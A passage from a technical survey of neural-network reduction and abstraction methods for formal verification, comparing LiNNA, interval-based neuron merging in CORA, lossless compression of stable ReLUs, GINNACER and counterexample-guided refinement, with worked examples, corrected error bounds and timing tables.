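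The variance ranking also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying the incoming weight of z1 by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 doesn't change the network's function, but it multiplies the variance of z1 by 100 and moves it to the top of the ranking. The greedy heuristic has a similar weakness. It ignores outgoing weights, so a large error in a neuron that barely affects the next layer can count for more than a small error in an influential one.

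### What the better choices cost

Chau and colleagues timed all four combinations of basis and coefficient methods on an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. They ran each combination at a range of reduction rates.

| Basis | Coefficients | mean time | fastest and slowest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| variance | projection | 1.5 s | 1.3–1.5 s |
| variance | linear programming | 16 s | 2.4–28 s |
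| greedy | projection | 47 s | 13–64 s |
| greedy | linear programming | 5,130 s | 774–7,420 s |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 2 seconds for variance with linear programming, which is close to the fastest run but not the mean. An example in the *LiNNA* documentation supports the appendix, with an estimate of about 10 seconds for the same combination on a network of this size at 30% reduction.

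Projection is faster partly because the matrix (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ is the same for every neuron removed from a layer, whereas linear programming requires solving a separate problem for each. Switching to linear programming adds about 15 seconds with the variance heuristic but almost an hour and a half with the greedy heuristic. The greedy search therefore probably solved linear programmes to assess its candidates as well as to find the final coefficients.

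The extra time improved accuracy only slightly. Greedy projection was the most accurate of the four combinations except at reduction rates near 90%. Variance with projection was almost as accurate as greedy linear programming, and more accurate at high reduction rates. On a CIFAR-10 network with three layers of 2,500 neurons, the variance heuristic did slightly better than the greedy one. This is probably because greedy selection optimises the fit to activations on the training samples, while the test measures how often the final classification is correct.

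Both heuristics slow down on larger networks, greedy projection much more than variance with projection. Going from three to seven layers of 100 neurons increased the median time from 56 to 230 seconds for greedy projection and from 1.5 to 3 seconds for variance with projection. For four layers, increasing the width from 50 to 500 neurons doubled the mean time of variance with projection, from about 1.5 to 3 seconds. Chau and colleagues recommend variance with projection and use it as LiNNA's standard form.

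On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, accuracy stayed fairly stable until LiNNA had removed about 60% of the neurons, but on CIFAR-10 it dropped sooner. Chau and colleagues attribute the difference to the size and accuracy of the networks, since fully connected networks are harder to train well on CIFAR-10.

### Weights in place of activations

According to its documentation, *LiNNA* has a command-line option that represents each neuron by its vector of incoming weights instead of its activation vector. The tool then chooses the basis, finds the coefficients and updates the outgoing weights as before. The documentation estimates a running time of 5 seconds using weights and 10 seconds using activations, with otherwise identical settings. The difference may be because weight vectors have one entry per neuron in the previous layer instead of one per sample.

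The documentation mentions no biases, and omitting them can hide a large error. In the running example, z2 and z3 both have an incoming weight of 2, so both appear to equal 2·z1. Removing them gives z1 an outgoing weight of 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, and the output is x, which is 1 too low at x = 0.5 and at x = 1. Adding the bias to each vector would at least reveal the problem, because the vector of z3 would be (2, −1), which is not a multiple of (1, 0).

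Even if a linear combination of other neurons' weights and biases exactly matches those of the replaced neuron, the activations may differ, because ReLU is not linear. The incoming weight of ReLU(−x) is −1 times that of ReLU(x), so the procedure would replace ReLU(−x) with −ReLU(x). At x = 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 but −ReLU(x) is −1. Chau and colleagues say that syntactic abstraction allows guarantees for any input. This holds for bisimulation, where neurons with equal weights and biases always take equal values, but it does not automatically extend to linear combinations of weights.

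An exact match does carry over to the activations in some cases. If all the neurons involved are active, their activations equal their pre-activations, which depend linearly on weights and biases. A non-negative multiple of a single neuron is also exact, as with z2 = 2·z1. For several basis neurons with non-negative coefficients, the match gives a bound in one direction, since

ReLU(Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ) ≤ Σⱼ αⱼReLU(hⱼ).

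The replacement is then never too small, which is enough to prove an upper bound on the output if increasing the neuron's value can only increase the output. But ordinary least squares can produce negative coefficients, so LiNNA would need an extra constraint to use this property. In Chau and colleagues' experiments, the version based on weights was less accurate than the one based on activations.

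### The error theorem

If the weighted sums match the removed neurons exactly on X, the abstract network has the same outputs as the original on X. Chau and colleagues note that exact matches virtually never occur in real networks, so they prove a theorem about how the error from approximate matches grows from layer to layer.

Let δ be the largest error that earlier replacements have caused in the current layer's basis neurons, and let ε be the largest difference on X between a removed neuron and its weighted sum. ε uses the original activations, without any changes to earlier layers. The pre-activations of the next layer then change by

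Σⱼ W̃ⱼ(z̃ⱼ − zⱼ) + Σᵢ Wᵢ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼzⱼ − zᵢ),

where z̃ⱼ is the value of basis neuron j in the abstract network. The first sum passes on the errors that were already there. The second adds the error from replacing neurons in this layer. An activation function with steepness at most λ multiplies the total by no more than λ, which is 1 for ReLU.

Chau and colleagues bound the first sum by (‖W‖ + η)δ and the second by ‖W‖ε. Here ‖W‖ measures the size of the original weights, and η is meant to cover the weight that moves from removed neurons to basis neurons:

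η ≥ |Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ|.

Taking the largest value of each constant over all layers, they set a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε. The error after each layer is then at most a times the previous error plus b. The input is unchanged, so the error starts at zero, and after L layers, including the input and output layers, it is at most

b(1 + a + a² + … + aᴸ⁻²) = b(aᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/(a − 1).

This sum grows exponentially with depth when a > 1. For λ = 1, ‖W‖ = 2, η = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, a = 2.5 and b = 0.02. The bound is then about 0.51 for L = 5, which means three hidden layers, and about 51 for L = 10. The formula could start one layer later, because LiNNA never replaces inputs and so the first hidden layer's basis neurons have no error. This would lower the bounds to about 0.2 and 20, but they would still grow exponentially with depth.

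The theorem covers only inputs in X, although Chau and colleagues call it an "Over-approximation Guarantee". *Abstraction of Neural Network*, a page by their research group, Live Lab, also describes LiNNA and DeepAbstract as reducing networks "while keeping guarantees". Running both networks on every sample in X gives the exact difference rather than a bound, and takes far less computation than a verification query. The theorem is useful for verification only if ε also holds for unsampled inputs.

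### Correcting the bound

Two steps in the proof fail even for inputs in X. In the first, η sums the coefficients with their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. For example, if a removed neuron has an outgoing weight of 1 and coefficients 1 and −1, then η is zero. But if the errors of the two basis neurons are +δ and −δ, the weighted sum changes by δ − (−δ) = 2δ.

The other terms in the bound don't always make up for this. Suppose zᵢ = zⱼ − zₖ exactly on X, and the outgoing weights of zⱼ, zₖ and zᵢ are 1, −1 and 1. Replacing zᵢ by this combination gives zⱼ and zₖ weights of 2 and −2, so errors of +δ in zⱼ and −δ in zₖ change the next layer's sum by 4δ. The proof bounds this change by 3δ if ‖W‖ is the sum of the absolute incoming weights, or by δ if it is the column-sum norm, as the notation suggests.

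Projection can easily produce coefficients like these. When two basis neurons behave almost identically, the best fit to a third may use a large multiple of their small difference, with coefficients such as 100 and −99. These sum to 1, so they contribute little to η, but errors of +δ in the first basis neuron and −δ in the second change the result by 199δ.

The second problem is the norm. The theorem uses ‖W‖₁, which normally means the largest absolute column sum, here the largest total absolute outgoing weight of any one neuron. This norm suits errors summed over all neurons, but ε is the error of a single neuron. Suppose ten neurons in a layer each receive their own input with weight 1, output ε on a sample, and feed the same output with weight 1. If LiNNA replaces them all with zero, the output falls by 10ε. The largest column sum is 1, so the theorem's bound is only 2ε.

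Both problems disappear if we measure errors by their largest absolute value and weights by the largest absolute row sum, which is the total incoming weight of one neuron. From the expression for the change in pre-activations, the error in the next layer is at most

λ(‖W̃‖δ + ‖W_I‖ε),

where W̃ contains the new outgoing weights of the basis neurons and W_I the original outgoing weights of the removed ones. The algorithm has already computed W̃, so using it directly is no harder than estimating its size through η. In the example with weights 2 and −2, ‖W̃‖ is 4 and the bound is exact.

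The correction can also make the bound tighter. For the abstract network 2.2x and X = {0.5, 1}, ε is 0.4, because 0.8·z1 exceeds z3 by that much at x = 0.5. The theorem's formula with row sums has ‖W‖ = 3 and η = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which gives a bound of 6.24. The corrected bound starts with δ = 0 and has ‖W_I‖ = 2, so it is 0.8. If we also use a separate ε for each removed neuron, z2 contributes nothing and the bound falls to 0.4, which is the true largest error. The corrected bound still multiplies the error by ‖W̃‖ in every layer, so it can grow exponentially with depth.

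### Comparison with the bisimulation bound

Prabhakar proves a similar bound for δ-bisimulation, which merges neurons whose weights and biases agree up to δ. In both bounds, each layer multiplies the existing error by a constant factor and adds new error. The bounds differ in the size of the factor, the source of the new error and the inputs they cover.

| | δ-bisimulation (corrected misprint) | LiNNA (as printed) |
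|---|---|---|
| Growth factor for ReLU | 2 × width × largest single weight | ‖W‖ + η |
| New error in each layer | differences in weights and biases, multiplied by activation size | differences in activations on X, multiplied by weights |
| Inputs covered | all, with a bound that grows with the input | only those in X |

Chau and colleagues call their bound better than Prabhakar's partly because theirs covers a set of inputs, while Prabhakar's, they say, is based on one specific input. But Prabhakar's formula depends on the input only through its largest absolute value, so inserting the maximum of that value over a bounded region gives a bound for the whole region. That region is much larger than LiNNA's finite set of samples.

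Their other objection is that Prabhakar's bound needs the network's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change relative to the inputs and is hard to compute exactly. But an upper bound on the constant is enough, and multiplying the row sums of the layers gives one quickly. This upper bound can be very loose, so the objection has some merit, but LiNNA's formula also multiplies layer norms.

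LiNNA's growth factor does have an advantage when weights differ in size. If a neuron receives one weight of 1 and 99 weights of 0.1, LiNNA uses the row sum, 10.9, while Prabhakar's formula takes 100 × 1 and doubles it to 200. The proof for bisimulation would also work with the row sum and without the doubling, so the advantage comes from a more careful calculation, not from linear combinations.

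We can compare the bounds on the running example by reducing it to one hidden neuron with each method. Merging all three neurons requires δ = 1. For inputs up to 1, Prabhakar's formula gives

(12² − 1) × 4/11 = 52,

while the true error on [0, 1] is between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on which neuron represents the group. LiNNA's formula gives 6.24 for a true error of 0.4. Both formulas greatly overestimate the error. The smaller true error comes from LiNNA's coefficients, which account for the different slopes of z1 and z2.

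### Errors on unseen images

A sampled ε would be more convincing if errors on new inputs rarely exceeded it. Chau and colleagues claim in their introduction that the error on unseen data is "always closely bounded" by the error on the training data. Their test at a 30% reduction contradicts "always", since the test error exceeded the largest training error for some neurons.

In an appendix, Chau and colleagues repeated the test on the three-layer MNIST network at reduction rates from 10% to 90%. The ratios were most stable in the first hidden layer and least stable in the last. Their geometric means over images stayed below 0.3 in all cases but one, even at 90%. The largest ratios rose steadily with the reduction rate. Chau and colleagues suggest that as the network shrinks, failures become only slightly more common but more severe.

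The geometric mean gives little information about such failures. If the ratio is 0.01 on 99 images and 10 on one image, the geometric mean is about 0.011, even though the error on that image is ten times the largest error in training. Removing more neurons also increases the training error in the denominator, so the ratio can stay the same while the actual error grows. These measurements support using LiNNA to preserve typical behaviour, but they don't provide a value of ε for a proof. Chau and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet supports transferring conclusions on the basis of these small typical errors.

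### From samples to an input region

The corrected layer bound does not require X to be finite. If every ε holds throughout an input region, the final error bound holds there too. On [0, 1], the largest difference between z3 and 0.8·z1 is 0.4, which happens to occur at the sample x = 0.5. The abstract output 2.2x ranges over [0, 2.2], so the original output must lie in [−0.4, 2.6]. If we extend the region to [0, 1.5], the difference reaches 0.8 at x = 1.5, where z3 is 2 and 0.8·z1 is 1.2, so the 0.4 measured on the samples would be too small.

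LiNNA has removed the only unstable neuron here, so linear bounds on the abstract network are exact and all the looseness comes from ε. Adding a constant term to the linear combination would reduce ε. On [0, 1], z3 lies between z1 − 0.5 and z1, so we can replace it with z1 − 0.25 and an error of at most 0.25. The original output then lies within 0.25 of 2x + 0.25, which gives the range [0, 2.5]. The zonotope method gave the same range earlier because its two parallel lines describe the same strip around z3. A linear combination with a valid error bound can therefore serve the same purpose as linear bounds on an activation function while also removing the neuron.

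One could also bound the final output difference directly. The method in *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* requires the two networks to have the same number of inputs and the larger one to have at least as many hidden layers. LiNNA changes neither number, so its abstract networks meet both conditions. But the method still has to analyse the original network, so it is useful mainly when one bound can be reused for many later queries over the same region.

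## Merging neurons using bounds that hold over an input region

Unlike DeepAbstract and LiNNA, which measure errors on samples, Ladner and Althoff compute an interval for each neuron that holds over the entire input region. They delete neurons with narrow intervals and pass those intervals on to the next layer. The method needs only the range of each activation, so it works for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and any other function that acts on one neuron at a time. It is part of CORA, a MATLAB toolbox that computes sets containing every possible output of a system.

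### Replacing a neuron with its interval

Let B be the neurons to delete from a layer and R the neurons that remain. The merge rule has three steps.

1. Delete the incoming weights and biases of the neurons in B.
2. Delete their outgoing weights, W_B, from the next layer's weight matrix.
3. Replace the next layer's bias b with b + W_B·I_B, where I_B contains the intervals of the deleted neurons.

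Deleting a neuron with interval [l, u] and outgoing weight w adds the range between wl and wu to the next layer's bias, so the bias becomes an interval.

To see that the rule is sound, take any input in the region. In the original network, the next layer's pre-activations are

W_R·z_R + W_B·z_B + b.

Since z_B lies in I_B, the middle term lies in W_B·I_B, so the set the reduced network computes contains the true pre-activations. Every later layer applies the same function to a set that contains the true values, so the final set contains the true output. The same argument applies to deletions in later layers.

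In the running example, deleting z3 over [0, 1] gives [−1, 3], as before. If the region is [0, 0.6], z3 lies in [0, 0.2] and the result is [−0.2, 1.8].

| Treatment of z3 | output range on [0, 1] | output range on [0, 0.6] |
|---|---|---|
| deleted, interval in the bias | [−1, 3] | [−0.2, 1.8] |
| parallel lines (zonotope) | [0, 2.5] | [0, 1.77] |
| linear bounds with s = 0 | [0, 3] | [0, 1.8] |
| linear bounds with s = 1 | [0, 2] | [0, 1.6] |
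| true range | [0, 2] | [0, 1.6] |

A constant interval bounds the neuron with two horizontal lines. Linear bounds with s = 0 have the same lower line for z3, so they give the same upper bound on y. Their upper line, x/3 on [0, 0.6], is zero at x = 0, where the interval still allows z3 = 0.2. This is why deletion gives a negative lower bound. With linear bounds, a better slope can also improve the upper bound, but a deleted neuron has no slope to adjust.

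### Choosing which neurons to delete

Ladner and Althoff select neurons with merge buckets. A bucket with value v and tolerance δ contains neurons whose entire interval lies within [v − δ, v + δ]. They create buckets in two ways:

- Static buckets use the values at which an activation function levels off: 0 and 1 for sigmoid, −1 and 1 for tanh, and 0 for ReLU.
- Dynamic buckets use the midpoints of the neurons' own intervals. The algorithm keeps the buckets disjoint and uses only those with at least two neurons.

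On [0, 0.6], z3 enters the static ReLU bucket once δ reaches 0.2. With δ = 0, that bucket contains only neurons that are zero throughout the region, so deleting them causes no error.

Ladner and Althoff's merge rule uses each deleted neuron's own interval and moves the neuron's contribution into the next layer's bias. They describe the neurons in a bucket as merging into one neuron with the constant output v, but v doesn't appear in the rule. The error from deleting two neurons is therefore the same whether or not they share a bucket. For example, z1 and z3 both have the interval [0, 1] over the input region [0, 1], but deleting them adds [0, 1] and [−1, 0] to the output, and these intervals don't cancel.

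The error depends on the width of each interval and the size of the outgoing weights. Dynamic buckets therefore keep some neurons that could be deleted with very little error. For example, a neuron with the interval [5, 5.01] stays in the network if no other neuron has similar values. The tolerance also ignores outgoing weights, so the method can merge a neuron whose narrow interval has a large effect on the next layer.

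The algorithm chooses δ based on the share of neurons to keep. The paper calls this share the "reduction rate", although the term usually means the share removed. The algorithm repeatedly multiplies δ by ten until the buckets contain enough neurons, then finds a suitable value by binary search. The first attempt keeps only a small share of the neurons. If the verifier can't prove the property, the algorithm keeps more neurons and tries again, and at 100% it uses the original network.

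As printed, the binary search may never end. If 70% of a layer's ReLUs are always zero, at most 30% remain in the static version even at δ = 0, so no tolerance leaves 50%. An implementation needs a limit on the number of steps.

Building a zonotope for a wide layer takes a lot of computation, which the reduction is meant to avoid, so CORA uses interval arithmetic to bound the next layer's activations. It encloses the current zonotope in intervals, computes the activation ranges from them and deletes neurons before propagating the zonotope through the smaller layer.

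Ladner and Althoff call these ranges tight because the look-ahead covers only one step. However, enclosing the zonotope in intervals discards the dependencies between neurons. In the running example, the zonotope for z3 has the range [−0.5, 1], so the look-ahead gives [−1, 3.5] for a further neuron with pre-activation y, whereas the zonotope itself gives [0, 2.5]. The wider ranges are sound, but with them fewer neurons fall into the buckets and deleting a neuron adds more error.

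### Convolutional networks

A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Written as a matrix, it is a linear layer with many repeated and zero weights, so the merge rule applies unchanged. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours and produce similar activations, but these may lie anywhere in the activation function's range, so Ladner and Althoff use dynamic buckets here. On a convolutional network with sigmoid activations, dynamic buckets removed a large share of the neurons, while static buckets removed hardly any.

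The same idea can shrink the input image. Ladner and Althoff add two layers in front of the network, with a ReLU layer between them. Pixel values are never negative, so these layers return the image unchanged, and the algorithm can reduce the ReLU layer. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a truck with perturbations of up to 0.01 per pixel, 21 buckets covered all 3,072 pixel values. Displaying each bucket as a single value reduced the picture from 983 colours to 178.

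A zonotope for an image normally starts with one noise variable per pixel value, so reducing the number of inputs also speeds up every later layer. On an MNIST convolutional network with sigmoid activations, the mean number of inputs fell from 784 to 28, and the mean computation time fell from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

### How many neurons remained

For image networks, Ladner and Althoff averaged their results over 100 correctly classified test images. They varied the perturbation size ε and the tolerance δ on two MNIST networks with six hidden layers of 200 neurons. In the following table, "proved" means the share of images verifiable on the original network that were also verifiable on the reduced network.

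| ε | δ | sigmoid: neurons kept | sigmoid: proved | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | 37% | 99% | 55% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 0.0001 | 64% | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 13% | 98% | 31% | 92% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 28% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 59% | 100% | 29% | 100% |

For the sigmoid network, a larger tolerance removed many more neurons but made some proofs fail. The reduced ReLU network stayed about the same size when δ varied by a factor of 1,000, because most of the deleted neurons were always zero. Nearly all of its reduction was therefore exact, and the interval biases contributed little. At ε = 0.001, the largest tolerance kept more ReLU neurons than the smaller tolerances did. Deleting too many neurons in early layers widens the ranges in later layers, so fewer neurons there fit into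 the bucket.

Three other benchmarks tested different sizes and architectures:

- On MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons, 5 to 15% of the neurons remained at ε = δ = 0.01, and the reduced networks still verified every image.
- On three CIFAR-10 networks with two convolutional and three fully connected layers, the automatic method kept about 10% on average at ε = 0.01.
- The largest network had four convolutional layers with up to 32,768 neurons each. The method reduced it at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, and kept fewer neurons for the smaller perturbation, mainly in the early layers.

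Verification time fell roughly in line with the share of neurons kept. In this timing test, the original sigmoid network took 0.97 seconds per image and an original convolutional network took 3.76 seconds.

Ladner and Althoff's evidence on tightness consists of the proof rates above and plots for individual cases, with no figure for how much the output bounds widened. For one difficult MNIST image at ε = 0.01, the sigmoid network had to keep at least 30% of its neurons for the bounds to be tight enough for a proof.

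### Reusing a reduced network

A reduced network remains valid on any subset of its original region, because the intervals still contain every value the deleted neurons take there. It can fail outside the region. For example, the network built for [0, 0.6] returns [2.8, 3] at x = 1, where the true output is 2.

Reusing a reduction on a subset can also miss a better one. On [0, 0.5], the same network gives the range [−0.2, 1.5], although z3 is zero throughout this region. A new reduction would delete z3 without error and give the true range, [0, 1.5].

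When branch and bound splits the input region into smaller parts, Ladner and Althoff propose reducing the network once and using the reduced network for every part. They tested this on an ACAS Xu query, splitting the region along the input with the most influence. The reduced network kept 61% of the neurons, and verification, including the time for the reduction, took 4.21 seconds instead of 7.38.

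However, splitting the input region can't remove the error from deleting a neuron. If we delete z3 over [0, 1] and then split at 0.5, the two output ranges are [−1, 1.5] and [0.5, 3]. Together they still cover [−1, 3], and further splits don't help because the output set at x = 0 is always [−1, 0]. In the original network, z3 is stable on each half, so one split makes linear bounds exact. For a difficult query, the verifier may therefore have to repeat the reduction on the smaller regions.

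A second application is a quadrotor controlled by a neural network. Showing that it stays near a target altitude requires bounding its state at each time step. Ladner and Althoff took the set of possible states after four seconds, enlarged it by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the controller for that region. They could use the reduced controller in 60% of the remaining steps. Whenever the states left the enlarged region, the algorithm switched back to the original controller, but could return to the reduced one after a single step.

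### Removing neurons without error

A ReLU that never changes state over the region is stable, and it can be removed without changing the network's output there. It contributes nothing if it is always off, and if it is always on, it is a linear function of the previous layer, so its contribution can be transferred to other neurons.

Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam (2020), in *Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks*, look for always-on neurons whose incoming weights are linear combinations of the others'. If wᵢ = Σ αₖwₖ for kept neurons k, then

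zᵢ = Σ αₖzₖ + bᵢ − Σ αₖbₖ.

Merging adjusts the kept neurons' outgoing weights to account for the sum, and the next layer's bias to account for the constants. On [0.5, 1], all three neurons of the running example are active, with z2 = 2·z1 and z3 = 2·z1 − 1. Keeping only z1 gives y = z1 + 1, which equals x + 1 exactly. LiNNA uses similar sums, but the equality here holds throughout the region and includes a constant term, which LiNNA omits.

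Zhong, Wang and Khoo (2023), in *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction*, instead replace the always-on neurons with new ones, one for each neuron in the next layer. Each new neuron computes the old neurons' combined contribution to its next-layer neuron. They raise each new neuron's bias until it stays on throughout the region and subtract the same amount in the next layer. In the running example on [0, 1], z1 and z2 become a single neuron, ReLU(3x), and y is still exact.

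This helps only if more than n neurons are always on. The output layer is usually small, so Zhong and colleagues start with the last hidden layer and work backwards. Serra and colleagues instead keep as many always-on neurons as there are independent weight vectors, a number that can't exceed the width of the previous layer. For each layer, one could use whichever method leaves fewer neurons.

Finding stable neurons can be as hard as verification. Serra and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programmes, but stop solving each one as soon as it is clear whether the neuron is stable. Zhong and colleagues use CROWN's bounds. This method may miss a stable neuron, but it never classifies an unstable one as stable, so the reduction remains exact.

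The size of the region greatly affects how many neurons can be removed. Serra and colleagues required their compressed networks to be exact for all possible MNIST images. They could remove nothing from networks trained without a penalty on large weights. With a small penalty, networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons lost 15% of their neurons and were slightly more accurate than networks trained without the penalty. A penalty five times as large raised the share of neurons removed to 31% but lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 97.1%. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) extends this work.

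Zhong and colleagues considered only small perturbations of one image at a time, and many more neurons were stable. These are the results for five of their 12 networks.

| Network | ReLUs before | mean after reduction | share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, six fully connected layers | 1,536 | 992 | 65% |
| MNIST, six-layer convolutional | 48,064 | 3,251 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide convolutional | 6,244 | 567 | 9% |
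| CIFAR-10, residual with ten layers | 14,436 | 7,607 | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, large residual | 286,820 | 7,207 | 2.5% |

The reduction took between 0.14 and 3.5 seconds on average. In residual networks, some values skip layers, so the algorithm first converts these networks to ordinary sequences of layers, using always-on neurons to carry the skipped values through.

On average across the networks, the reduced versions were 10.6 times smaller, but verification became only about 1.5 times faster. Zhong and colleagues measured this with α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN with branch and bound. The speed-up was 1.12 on the fully connected MNIST network and 2.52 on the large CIFAR-100 network. With the reduction, the verifier also proved 11 more properties within 300 seconds each. The speed-up is probably much smaller than the reduction in size because all the unstable neurons remain. They determine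 how many cases the verifier may have to check, while removing stable neurons only makes each case faster to check.

### Bounds that hold for every input

The reductions so far depend on the input region. An abstraction that holds for every input avoids this restriction but can be extremely loose. Ladner and Althoff cite INNAbstract, which uses interval weights and can shrink an ACAS Xu network to ten neurons, but returns output sets with a radius of up to 10¹⁷.

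Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, try to limit this looseness by making the abstraction exact at one chosen input, the centre. For each input, their method, GINNACER, returns an interval that contains the true output, and at the centre this interval is a single point. GINNACER builds each layer in four steps.

1. Find out which ReLUs are on at the centre. Rewrite those as ReLU(h) = h + ReLU(−h), so that every remaining ReLU term is zero at the centre.
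2. For a lower bound on each neuron, drop its ReLU term, which can't be negative.
3. For an upper bound, divide the neurons into groups and give each group one shared ReLU. Its incoming weights and bias are the largest in the group, as in max-min merging. Accept a group only if its shared ReLU is zero at the centre.
4. Pass the lower and upper bounds to the next layer with interval arithmetic.

The third step requires non-negative inputs. If the network's inputs can be negative, GINNACER first splits each x into ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), which adds two ReLUs per input.

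Take the running example for all x ≥ 0, with the centre at 0.25. Here z1 and z2 are on and z3 is off, so the first step gives

z1 = x + ReLU(−x), z2 = 2x + ReLU(−2x), z3 = ReLU(2x − 1).

The first two neurons can share ReLU(−x), which is zero for every x ≥ 0, so their bounds are exact. Adding z3 to the group would change the shared term to ReLU(2x), which is 0.5 at the centre, so z3 needs its own group. The output then lies between 3x − ReLU(2x − 1) and 3x, an interval that is exact up to x = 0.5 and widens to [2, 3] at x = 1. Max-min merging combined the same two neurons but was exact only at x = 0.

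If the centre is at 1 instead, all three neurons can share a single term, ReLU(1 − x). On [0, 1], the output then lies in [2x, 3 − x]. These bounds are exact at x = 1 but widen to [0, 3] at x = 0. The choice of centre affects the number of ReLUs and where the bounds are tight.

Manino and colleagues compared GINNACER with interval neural networks, the max-min merging of Elboher and colleagues, and FastLin's parallel linear bounds. They used four networks, for avoiding collisions, recognising digits, detecting unusual machine sounds and detecting people in photographs. For each network, they picked a centre, sampled 10,000 points on the surface of a cube around it, and recorded the widest output interval at any of these points.

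GINNACER's intervals were several orders of magnitude narrower than those of the other two global methods, and similar to FastLin's. Far from the centre, FastLin was tighter on the larger layers of the photograph network, but Manino and colleagues had to recompute its bounds for each cube, while GINNACER used the same abstraction throughout. The comparison probably understates how good interval neural networks can be, because the pairs of neurons to merge were chosen at random.

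GINNACER reduces the number of ReLUs but must still compute the linear term h for every neuron that is on at the centre. Evaluating the abstract MNIST network took about four times as long as evaluating the original, although the measurements were noisy and the code was not optimised for this task. Having fewer ReLUs could still help a verifier by reducing the number of cases it has to consider, but Manino and colleagues did not time any verification queries. The method works only for ReLU networks, and because the abstraction must be exact at the centre, it cannot make some merges that other global methods allow.

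### Proofs that another program can check

A program can contain mistakes even if the merge rule it applies has been proved sound, so some verifiers record a proof of each result that a smaller, independent program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* adapts this approach to CORA's reductions and to Marabou, a verifier that can already produce proofs for ordinary networks.

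The combined proof has two parts. One shows that the abstract network has no unsafe output for any input in the region, and the other shows that its outputs include all the original network's outputs for that region. Together they imply that the original network is safe on the region. The algorithm first verifies the abstract network without recording a proof, and produces the two parts only if verification succeeds.

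Marabou handles the first part, but interval biases require extra steps. An ordinary network returns one output for each input, while the abstract network returns a set. The property must therefore say that no member of this set is unsafe. The intervals also need to be rewritten in a form that Marabou accepts. For the running example on [0, 0.6], where deleting z3 adds [−0.2, 0] to the output's bias, there are two options:

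- Replace the equation for y with the inequalities z1 + z2 − 0.2 ≤ y ≤ z1 + z2.
- Add an input p with −0.2 ≤ p ≤ 0 and write y = z1 + z2 + p.

The first option adds inequalities and the second adds variables. Either allows Marabou to produce its usual proof.

The second part first rewrites every bias b of the original network as the interval [b, b], which puts the two networks in the same form without changing any outputs. For each layer, the checker then confirms that the remaining weights and biases match the original and that the new interval equals W_B·I_B. It must also verify that I_B contains all the deleted neurons' values. It can do this with exact arithmetic because it doesn't have to search for a good reduction. If these checks pass, the output set after each deletion contains the one before it, so the final abstract network's output set contains the original network's.

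An error in the paper's example shows why such checks are useful. The example deletes three neurons and correctly calculates their contribution to the output's bias as [−0.55, −0.45]. But the later encoding for Marabou uses [−0.05, 0.45], the range given earlier for the whole output, so Marabou would be proving a property of the wrong network.

According to the paper, abstraction should make proofs smaller, since the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of case splits. This is plausible when the reduction removes unstable neurons, but removing always-off neurons saves no splits because they don't need any. The paper describes work in progress and reports no implementation or measurements.

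## Refining an abstraction that is too coarse

A spurious counterexample shows that an abstract network is too coarse for the query. For example, after max-min merging of z1 and z2, the property y ≤ 2.5 has a spurious counterexample at x = 1, where the merged network outputs 3. The main decision in refinement is which neurons to restore.

### Choosing a neuron to split off

Elboher and colleagues run both networks on the spurious counterexample x and compare each original neuron v with the merged neuron v̄ that represents it. For every incoming edge, they multiply the change in weight by the change in value:

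|w − w̄| · |v(x) − v̄(x)|.

The algorithm then splits off the neuron with the highest product. In the running example at x = 1, the product is |1 − 2| · |1 − 2| = 1 for z1 and 0 for z2, so the algorithm splits off z1. This restores the original network, because the group had only two members.

This rule has a weakness with larger groups. Suppose three neurons with incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3) are merged into one with weights (4, −1). On the input (1, 0), the original neurons output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron outputs 4. If all three outgoing weights are 1, the original neurons together contribute 7 to the output.

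| Neuron split off | score | contribution after the split |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 12 |
| (1, −2) | 9 | 9 |
| (4, −1) | 0 | 8 |
| (2, −3) | 4 | 10 |

The algorithm splits off the neuron with weights (1, −2), but splitting off the one with weights (4, −1) would bring the contribution closer to 7. The (4, −1) neuron scores zero because its value on this input already equals the merged neuron's. But removing it from the group lowers the weights that the other two neurons share. The score doesn't account for this reduction or for outgoing weights.

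A poor choice of split slows verification but doesn't affect soundness, since any grouping of neurons of the same class gives an over-approximation. A single split may not remove the counterexample. Elboher and colleagues' algorithm runs the verifier again after each refinement step, whereas Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps refining until the counterexample is gone and only then runs the verifier.

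### Results of the original loop

Elboher and colleagues combined their loop with the verifier Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. They compared two ways of building the first abstract network. One merges neurons until no further merge is possible. The other tests the property on some sample inputs after each merge and stops when an input violates it. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster, although they had expected the second method to save refinement steps. The reason may be that Marabou solves queries on very small networks so quickly that extra rounds matter little.

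They then compared this version with Marabou alone, with a time limit of 20 hours per query. The network sizes below include input and output neurons, and each original network has 310 neurons.

| Queries | solved by Marabou alone | solved with abstraction | median time, Marabou alone | median time with abstraction | mean size of final network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (two properties of each network) | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 |
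| 900 on robustness | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104 |

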